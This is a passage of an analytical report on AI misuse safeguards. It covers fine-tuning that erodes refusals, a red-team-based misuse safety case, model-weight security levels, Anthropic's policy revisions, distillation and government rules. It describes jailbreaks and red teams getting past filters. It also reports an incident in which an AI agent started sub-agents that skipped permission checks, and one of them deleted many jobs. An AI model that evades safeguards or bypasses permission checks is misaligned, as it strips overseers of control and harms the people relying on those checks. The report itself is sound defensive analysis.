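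To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues trained Meta's model on its own answers to the same questions. Harmful compliance rose far less than it had with the human-written answers, and in one case it fell at first. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the new content or style of the human-written answers rather than from the mechanics of training.

These percentages overstate how dangerous the models became. The test includes requests for unqualified medical or legal advice, and the grader counted one hate-speech request as fulfilled although the answer was essentially harmless. The models were also small and had no filters around them. But Qi and colleagues found a change in the same direction in the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo.

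A business that fine-tunes a model can't rely on the original's test results. CDT (2024), an American digital-rights group, asked the US AI Safety Institute to advise developers on how to tell their customers that risk assessments and guardrails may not carry over to downstream applications. A bank that trains a model on its customer-service records, for example, should compare refusals before and after training, using the exact version it will deploy and repeating the test several times because the results vary. If it retrains next month on newer records, it has to test again, because the same settings can produce a noticeably different model.

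Retiring a model has the same effect. Customers who lose their GPT-4.1 versions in January will have to switch to another model, and their old test results won't apply to it. OpenAI and Google Cloud both advise customers to do their own testing, which is reasonable because a provider can't know every customer's purpose. For the same reason, a business can't treat the provider's checks as its own safety case.

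The randomness is a problem for providers too. Suppose one training run in five passes a provider's safety test by chance. A customer who trains five times then has a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). The provider should therefore treat a pass after four failures with more suspicion than a pass on the first attempt.

### Building the case for a hosted model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step plan for evaluating safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the plan to a hypothetical AI assistant. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the institute, and Joshua Clymer had also led the 2024 safety-case guide that features the diamond thief. The table summarises how the example meets each step.

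| Step | What the hypothetical developer does |
|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve | Sets a limit on the expected harm from novices with under $30,000 who follow one particular route to a large-scale attack |
| Describe the safeguards | Lists refusal training, identity checks, filters on requests and answers, bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and repairs every 24 hours |
| Collect evidence that they are enough | Measures how long skilled testers need to get past them, and estimates the remaining risk |
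| Plan for assessment after release | Keeps testing, and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month |
| Justify the conclusion | Combines the evidence and its assumptions in a safety case |

In the example, the model could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that it lacks the capability. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. The developer then hires a red team, people with a record of defeating safeguards, to try to get useful answers to every request. It pays them well for success and gives them at least the resources a novice would have. It records how many of the requests each tester has gotten the model to fulfill over time.

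Bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer instead adds time to the testers' score each time it would have banned them. The penalty is based on how long a second team takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so experts have to estimate their effect.

The next step turns testers' time into risk. For any situation, the expected harm per year is

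R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The risk the assistant adds is R with the assistant in service minus R without it.

Safeguards affect p(t). An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model needs r/Q days to make r requests. If getting past the safeguards adds a total of E(r) days, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to make the same progress. Some attackers will give up before finishing.

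In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 10% chance of success if they finish. Each person needs 300 answers and asks for ten a day. Evading the safeguards takes a fifth of a day per answer, or 60 days for all 300.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist | Expected successes | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 5 | 0.5 | – |
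| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Safeguards after someone shares a universal jailbreak | 30 | 40 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The last row shows why testing before release isn't enough. A universal jailbreak works on any request with almost no effort, so one person's discovery can remove the delay for everyone. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep searching after release, including on social media and black markets, where attackers would look. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

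They chose the month arbitrarily, but they describe how to check whether it is short enough. They simulated many deployments in which the safeguards suddenly failed completely. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices needed a long time to finish an attack. They warn that a month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. This may often be true of hacking, since an AI agent can attempt a network attack much faster than a novice can learn to make a weapon.

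The method's main advantage is that it measures how much effort an attacker needs, which refusal rates leave out. Its weakness is that experts have to guess some of the inputs, such as how many people will try and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose each one so that it overstates the risk. But if the assumptions are too cautious, the system would keep raising false alarms, which would burden companies for little benefit.

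One of the false assumptions is that an attacker will make the same requests in the same order as before, however long the safeguards take to evade. An attacker might instead turn to an open-weight model whose refusals someone has already removed. When estimating what people could do without the assistant, the developer should therefore assume they can use such models. As these models improve, the hosted assistant will add less risk, even if total risk rises.

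The example also covers an assistant that customers can prompt but not train. A provider that offers a fine-tuning API would have to let its red team use the API too, and test bans and filters on the models the team produced. Otherwise, the provider would be measuring the effort required by a harder route than the one an attacker could take.

### What ends the claim

The safety case includes a promise that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support this promise with the developer's commitments and a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. If someone stole the weights, that judgement would be wrong, and every result that depended on the filters or bans would not apply to the stolen copy.

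The judgement also leaves out people inside the company. A developer that tests its model properly needs a helpful-only version, and some employees can use it. Others may be able to switch off filters or exempt an account from monitoring. An employee with that access doesn't need a jailbreak, so the 60 days that evasion takes in the simplified example don't apply. The provider can limit the problem by giving few people such access, recording what they do and requiring a second person to approve changes. A claim about outside attackers can still be accurate without these controls, but the provider shouldn't present it as covering employees too.

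A new jailbreak ends the claim more gradually, and the time taken to discover it matters as well as the time taken to repair it. In the simulation, the risk crossed the limit about 90 days after the jailbreak appeared, so a provider that needs 30 days for repairs has to discover it within about 60. If attackers keep it private for 75 days, the repair arrives on day 105, which is too late even though the provider kept its promise to act within a month of finding out. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks may shorten the delay if they exceed what an attacker would pay.

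If a repair fails, the provider can still withdraw the model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons. Businesses that have built products on the model would object to losing it overnight, and the provider would lose the revenue they bring in. A provider that relies on withdrawal in its safety case should therefore decide before release what evidence would trigger it and who may order it.

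## How well the weights must be guarded

Stealing the weights bypasses every server-side safeguard at once, so even excellent safeguards do little to reduce the total risk if theft is easy.

### Why theft can dominate the risk

Suppose a model would cause an amount of harm H in a year if anyone could use it without safeguards. The provider's server-side safeguards let through 0.1% of that harm, and there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights and shares them. The expected harm is then about

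0.001H + 0.05H = 0.051H,

and theft accounts for 0.05 ÷ 0.051, or about 98% of it. Making the filters ten times better would reduce the expected harm by less than 2%, whereas halving the chance of theft would reduce it by 49%.

A thief who kept the model private would probably cause much less harm than H. But theft would account for half of the expected harm even if the stolen copy caused only 2% of H.

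The 5% is invented, and the lack of publicly confirmed thefts up to December 2025 doesn't give us a better number. If ten companies had each guarded a valuable model for three years without a theft, the chance of theft could still be as high as 9.5% per company per year at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/30)). Even that assumes every theft becomes known. A theft may go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet.

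How much protection the weights need depends on H, what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied this reasoning to testing. The company assumed that jailbreaks and theft were possible, so it tested models without the safety training that could hide their abilities. It also left some margin in case a thief improved the model afterwards.

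Two of Anthropic's models show why the public product is the wrong guide to how well weights must be guarded. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of that report, Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with broader filters, and offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations because of its hacking ability. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

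The risk of theft also starts before release, as soon as the company has trained the model. Delaying a launch gives engineers time to improve the filters but doesn't protect the weights in the meantime. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy therefore allowed the company to continue training a dangerous model once its weight security was good enough, even if the safeguards on customer use weren't ready.

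### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, proposed the security scale that much of the industry now refers to. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company's protection would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
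| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

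A company that claims SL3 is predicting that ten professionals with a million dollars would probably fail. A list of security measures can support that prediction but can't prove it, because attackers need only one gap the list missed.

Much of the work at the lower levels is ordinary security done thoroughly. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls, including hardware security keys, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the system, which works because the weights are so large. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes. A thief could send that out in about six hours at one gigabit per second, but would need 26 days at ten megabits per second, giving the company much longer to notice. The model can still serve customers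 over a slow connection because written answers take up very little data.

Meeting the upper security levels would change how a company works. Nevo and colleagues recommend fully isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights. When Anthropic (2026) explained a rewrite of its policy, it quoted RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

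Anthropic has since tried some of these measures and reported the results in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments, mostly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to start running some models in isolation soon. It had put less effort into physical security to match.

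Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether the text leaving its systems came from a particular set of weights. The company describes its broad aim as ensuring that nobody has tampered with the output. Such a check could also make it harder to steal weights by disguising them as ordinary answers.

### How secure the companies are now

Outsiders have little direct evidence of any company's actual security level. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August report, Anthropic's protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack through a series of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can withstand those attackers. Its admission about itself is fairly strong evidence, because a company has little reason to understate its own security. Its statement about rivals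 is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their systems in the same way.

Anthropic also expects guarding the weights to get harder. It is using new data centres from providers whose security varies, and it thinks models are improving faster than defences. A company could therefore keep all its present controls and still fall to a lower security level.

The report describes one break-in that gave access to a model but not its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of finding out and says that nobody obtained any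 weights.

The incident is some evidence for both sides. Anthropic could end the contractors' access, which it couldn't have done if they had copied the weights. But its own monitoring apparently hadn't caught them in two weeks, which is a long time for an attacker to go unnoticed.

In another incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped their permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared, and a theft might not leave such a trace. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of its sensitive computers.

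### What the companies' frameworks require

Most leading developers have published a framework that sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. The table compares Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), with four documents from 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August). Companies revise these documents often, so anyone judging a present-day claim should check for newer versions of those four.

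| Company | Capability threshold | Weight security | Attackers left out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known types of chemical or biological weapon | At least the present "ASL-3" controls | States that target the company; employees who can get access to the weights | Company's own plan |
| Anthropic | Replacing scarce experts in developing new weapons, or dramatically speeding up AI research | Roughly SL4 | Developers and states that have joined a credible common safety regime | Recommendation for the whole industry |
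| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | A "High" standard of its own | Not specified | Commitment, which OpenAI may adjust if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Significant help with severe biological or cyber attacks | About SL2 | Organised criminals, insiders and states, by RAND's definition | Recommendation for the whole industry |
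| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerating AI research, or fully automating it | About SL3 for acceleration, SL4 for automation | States at SL3; their top-priority operations at SL4 | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Meta | "High" or "critical" risk of enabling a catastrophe | Access for a core research team or a few experts, with protection against theft | Not specified | Commitment, limited at the critical level to what is feasible and commercially practicable |
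| xAI | None; applies to its Grok models generally | Enough to stop a motivated non-state thief | States | Statement of current practice |

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind use RAND's security levels, so a customer can't tell whether OpenAI's "High" standard is stricter than Google DeepMind's SL2. The two companies that mention SL4 say the whole industry should reach it, and neither promises to reach it alone.

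Google DeepMind's security level for models with weapons-related capability, SL2, looks low. By RAND's definition, SL2 wouldn't be expected to stop a criminal group with a million dollars, and such a group could share a stolen model with many people who have no weapons expertise. Anthropic's controls for a similar capability are supposed to stop these groups.

### How Anthropic's security standard changed

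Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. ASL-3 included a deployment standard against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft.

The ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups with similar resources.

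To show it met the standard, Anthropic had to map likely attacks, control access to the weights, check its software suppliers, watch for intruders and commission independent testing by expert hackers. It expected this to take 5% to 10% of its staff. Its 2024 plans also included planting fake model weights as bait (Anthropic, 2026).

Hostile states were left out because further testing was expected to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. This is plausible for a model whose main risk is helping novices, because a large state already employs experts. But this covers only the state's own use of the model. A state might also pass the weights to an ally or an armed group, or lose them to another thief, and the model could then reach novices.

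Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Earlier, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version defined sophisticated insiders as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access, but no longer covered the staff best placed to steal the weights.

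Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. Later that month, it applied the standard for the first time, to a new model, Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

The company's first reason was that the danger from such models came from many people using them without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Its second was that the number of employees who might be capable of theft was too small to affect the risk much.

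The first reason may be right, but a company can repair its filters after a jailbreak and can't recall stolen weights. The second depends on numbers that Anthropic didn't give. If 50 employees could reach the weights, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of stealing them or helping someone else to, the chance of a theft would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%,

which is as large as the entire chance of theft in the earlier example. Cutting the number of employees to ten would lower it to about 1%. Requiring a second person's approval would help too, and Anthropic does require it. But a control that reduces insider risk isn't the same as a claim to withstand insiders, and since version 2.2 Anthropic hasn't made that claim for ASL-3.

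**The rewrite of 2026.** In Version 2.2, Anthropic also made a more demanding promise about future models. It would require at least an ASL-4 security standard, which would protect against theft by states, for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. More generally, it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If it couldn't secure an ASL-3 model even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights.

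Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this structure, and Anthropic has made smaller changes since. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer sets lists of controls for future levels. Instead, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, either through its products or through theft of the weights. What the argument has to cover depends on the capability:

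- For help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, it covers individuals and fairly small teams. The developer would probably need precautions against opportunistic theft.
- For developing new weapons, it covers well-resourced groups, and probably requires security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".
- For automated research, it covers any group of users, including those backed by the most capable states. The recommendation is again roughly SL4. The developer must also consider its own staff, up to and including the chief executive.

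A strong argument has an advantage over a checklist because the developer has to explain why its controls would stop a particular attacker. The argument also covers theft and misuse together, as the 98% example suggests it should.

The third recommendation doesn't quite fit RAND's scale. SL4 should stop a leading state's standard operations but not its top-priority ones, and a model that could automate AI research would obviously be a top-priority target. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that security should match the strongest plausible attacker who hasn't joined a credible safety regime. If the most capable states stayed outside such a regime, SL4 would probably be too low.

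### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a 10 November 2026 filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company recommends roughly SL4 for that threshold.

Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the company's models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. The second condition requires the company to observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress. If models normally improved as much in a year as a ninefold increase in computing power would allow, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

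Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card statement is about a single model and the decision is about where the research is heading.

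Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required, at minimum, security against state-level thieves. The two versions measure acceleration against different baselines, so the old requirement might not have applied in exactly the same month. Version 3.4 sets no required security level, but Anthropic says it will finish ambitious security research projects, keep detailed records of its AI development, and use AI to search those records for signs of theft or sabotage.

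Anthropic still had security work to do three weeks before the filing, according to its Roadmap. It aimed to have the records and the automated searches in place by 1 January 2027, and to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, almost eight months after it announced that it had met the threshold. It had recently added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matter more as it builds its own. It wrote that it couldn't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

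The gap may be less serious than the dates suggest, because Anthropic was describing models it expected to build, and it could still finish the improvements before they exist. But if AI is speeding up the research, the models may arrive sooner than expected when the schedule was set in October.

At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its "safety and security progress" by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay was meant to strengthen safeguards against people using the model for hacking. It might also give the security team time, but it doesn't by itself make the weights harder to steal.

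### Promises that outsiders can't check

Customers have to rely mostly on Anthropic to know whether it meets its ASL-3 security standard. The August report lists ten controls, but according to ai.rud.is, the company redacted its caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six. The secrecy is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it leaves readers unable to tell a control with a small exception from one that barely works.

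Even an honest company can be wrong about its own controls. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were off for the contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic missed the problem in its first risk report, in February 2026. After discovering it, the company wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Weight security also depends on a company knowing whether its controls work.

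Anthropic's policy requires some outside review. If a report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, a reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see the unredacted version and publish an opinion. Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold on the basis of future models, but that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed it, so the requirement may not apply until a later model crosses the threshold. The company also commissions a roughly annual review of whether it followed its procedures, but it doesn't cover how well the protections work.

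The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that under the 2026 rewrite Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. He saw almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong objected that the policy, once unconditional, now depends on what other companies do. The commenter said that nobody at Anthropic had described the commitments that way in several years of conversations.

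A footnote in the earlier policy, version 2.2, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. That exception depended on a rival's actions, whereas version 3.4 makes no unilateral promise of SL4. Someone who relied on the main text of the earlier policy could reasonably feel misled.

### Whether one company should go first

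Anthropic replies that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one careful company paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that tests of dangerous capability often give ambiguous results, which makes it hard to persuade others to act. It also says the American government has moved slowly. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

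For theft, a small calculation shows the force of this argument. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 5% chance of losing its weights. The chance that a thief gets at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

If one company made theft of its weights impossible, the overall chance of theft would fall only to 19%, because a thief could still target the other four. Halving the risk at all five companies would do more, lowering the overall chance to 12%.

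The argument fails when one company is clearly ahead, because its model is then the one worth stealing and better protection at its rivals makes little difference. Anthropic accepts this in an appendix to its policy. It commits to delaying development if it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. But the company admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether it is in the lead.

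The collective action problem is also a better excuse for not pausing than for not knowing how secure the weights are. A company may have good reasons to keep developing at SL3 while its rivals do the same, but outside experts could still test whether it is at SL3, whatever its rivals did.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right. For someone judging a safety claim, an admission that the weights aren't safe from states is more useful than a promise to meet ASL-4, which nobody had fully defined. But that promise would have put some pressure on Anthropic to reach ASL-4, more than a recommendation to the industry does.

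### Copying a model without stealing it

Perfect weight security wouldn't stop people from copying some of a model's ability. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and fine-tunes another model to imitate them. The developer needs only one or more accounts with access to the strong model, not its weights.

Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. Collecting 10,000 transcripts would cost $5,000, half the budget of an attacker at RAND's SL2, if each contained 20,000 tokens and the provider charged $25 per million tokens.

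Stealing the weights gives an attacker everything the model can do, whereas distillation passes on only what appears in the model's answers, and the attacker must already have another model good enough to learn from them. Server-side safeguards still apply to distillation, so if filters block every answer about weapons, those answers can't become training examples. But general skill in programming or planning can pass through a filter that looks for dangerous subjects, and the new model's developer doesn't have to give it any refusal training.

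The provider can make its answers less useful for training. Anthropic shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. A smaller model also shortens and rewords the notes that Fable 5 writes between tool calls. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on transcripts with these protections improved clearly less at coding and hacking than models trained on unprotected transcripts, though the results for biology were mixed. As of the August report, the company described its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

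People are already attempting this. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and that case was illicit distillation. The report includes only cases that Anthropic detected and considered notable, so it doesn't show how common distillation is.

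Blocking distillation could also encourage theft of the weights. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes its answers harder to learn from, because an attacker who can no longer get the capability through an account has more reason to steal it. A company that adds these restrictions should therefore expect better-funded theft attempts, and may need to raise its security level even if the model hasn't changed.

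## How governments treat safeguards that can be removed

So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to test a model with its refusals removed and how well to guard its weights. Governments have begun to set expectations on both, but few are binding. None of the main government texts clearly requires developers to test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing it.

| Text | Testing without safeguards | Open weights | Weight security | Binding? |
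|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft (US, January 2025) | Suggested | Covered, with advice to release in stages | In proportion to the risk, "if necessary" | No, and still a draft |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Implied, because developers must allow for weak testing and for people who get past safeguards | Exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk" | Required until the developer publishes or deletes the weights | The Act is; the Code is voluntary |
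| SB 53 (California) | Not required | Same duties as for closed models | Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Not required | Same duties as for closed models | Much as in California | From January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill in the US Congress) | Left to later rules | Coverage depends on computing power, revenue and spending | Large developers would publish their approach | Only if it passes |
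| Singapore Consensus (international, 2026) | Called for, including hostile fine-tuning | A priority for research | No standard set | No |
| Draft export controls (China, October 2026) | Not part of the proposal, as reported | Exempt if already public | Not part of the proposal, as reported | Not yet final |

### American guidance that never became final

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, because there was too little evidence that their marginal risk justified restrictions. It also recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the evidence changed. This advice is now mostly of historical interest, because no model available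 for download at the time could complete a simulated attack on a company network.

Six months later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, published more detailed guidance. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, is a draft set of voluntary guidelines on deliberate misuse. It covers large general-purpose models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It still covers a model whose developer supplies it with safeguards, so a high refusal rate doesn't exempt the model.

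NIST calls safeguards "often brittle". Its example is a model that complies once someone rewords a request, which is a milder problem than a model whose refusals someone has trained away. NIST's testing advice covers both. It says developers should use prompts, tools and fine-tuning to draw out a model's best performance, and if an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, developers should allow for that when interpreting the results. It also says red teams should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to direct access to the weights.

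NIST only suggests that developers "consider" testing a model without its safeguards, but developers of open-weight models would find it hard to follow its other recommendations without doing so. NIST recommends that the red team have at least as much information as the attacker, and comparable resources. An attacker can change an open-weight model's weights, so the red team should change them too.

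The draft is fairly strict about theft. A company should develop a model whose safety depends on secrecy only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access, and should adjust or halt development if it learns the risk has risen. NIST also recommends protection against insiders, such as requiring two people to approve access. Unlike RAND's levels, the draft doesn't specify what class of thief the protection should stop, so two companies could both follow the advice and have very different security.

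NIST suggests that developers offer a model through an API before releasing its weights, because options for rolling back published weights are "severely limited". It also advises them to leave a larger margin of safety where the possible harm is severe or uncertain, partly because people may learn how to improve the model or bypass its safeguards after release. It recommends working with hosting sites to deal with versions intended for misuse, which would include some of the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, but not clearly all of them.

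The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, commented on the first draft and reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the revision put more emphasis on marginal risk and made the guidelines more useful to developers of open models. CDT (2025) objected that the draft doesn't help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. A company that followed every recommendation would therefore have no basis for calling its model safe in general.

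NIST doesn't appear to have finalised or withdrawn the draft of AI 800-1. The public comment period ended in March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the executive order on which the draft was partly based, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute that wrote the draft into CAISI. In June 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news included two later documents in the same series, on the statistics of model testing and on monitoring models after release, but no final AI 800-1. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, still called it a draft when reporting that NIST planned to use it in new security guidance. So a company that claims to follow AI 800-1 is following a draft and can choose which parts to apply.

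### What CAISI has done instead

Much of CAISI's public work has been testing models, especially Chinese ones with open weights. It evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and, with its British counterpart, Kimi K3 in July. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* dates from November 2025, the same month Moonshot released the model.

Some of CAISI's results are easy to misread. An article in Just Security, an online journal about law and national security, cites a CAISI test in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Such refusal rates are more useful to a company choosing a chatbot for its staff than to anyone judging what a criminal could do with the weights. CAISI's measurements of hacking ability are more relevant to that judgment.

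According to the June 2026 list, CAISI also has an agreement to support testing when federal agencies buy AI systems. Purchasing rules could put some pressure on companies to take voluntary tests, since those that refuse may lose a customer, but a developer that gives its weights away has less reason to care about that loss.

On weight security, NIST has asked for public comments on a draft analysis of security in AI data centres. Like AI 800-1, it is a technical publication that sets no legal duty. The White House has also preferred voluntary measures. In August 2026, it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Because the framework is for American models, it leaves out Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone in the United States can download.

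### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four of the extra duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing the model against digital and physical attack. Free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

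The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Meta trained the Llama 3 family on about 15 trillion tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter version, C is about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, and for the 405-billion-parameter version it is about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so by this formula it would have needed over 300 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. It probably falls well short, although OpenAI considered its capabilities worth an expensive worst-case study. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but until it does, the developer doesn't have the extra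 duties.

The Act is vague about how companies should meet its requirements, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Regulators will assume that a company that signs and follows the Code has complied with the law, which CSET calls a "presumption of conformity". Other companies must show compliance in their own way.

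Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. They decide how much risk is acceptable but must define the levels in advance, which makes it harder to move the limit when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. They must also leave a safety margin. According to the overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the margin must allow for tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and for the chance that people will get round the model's safeguards.

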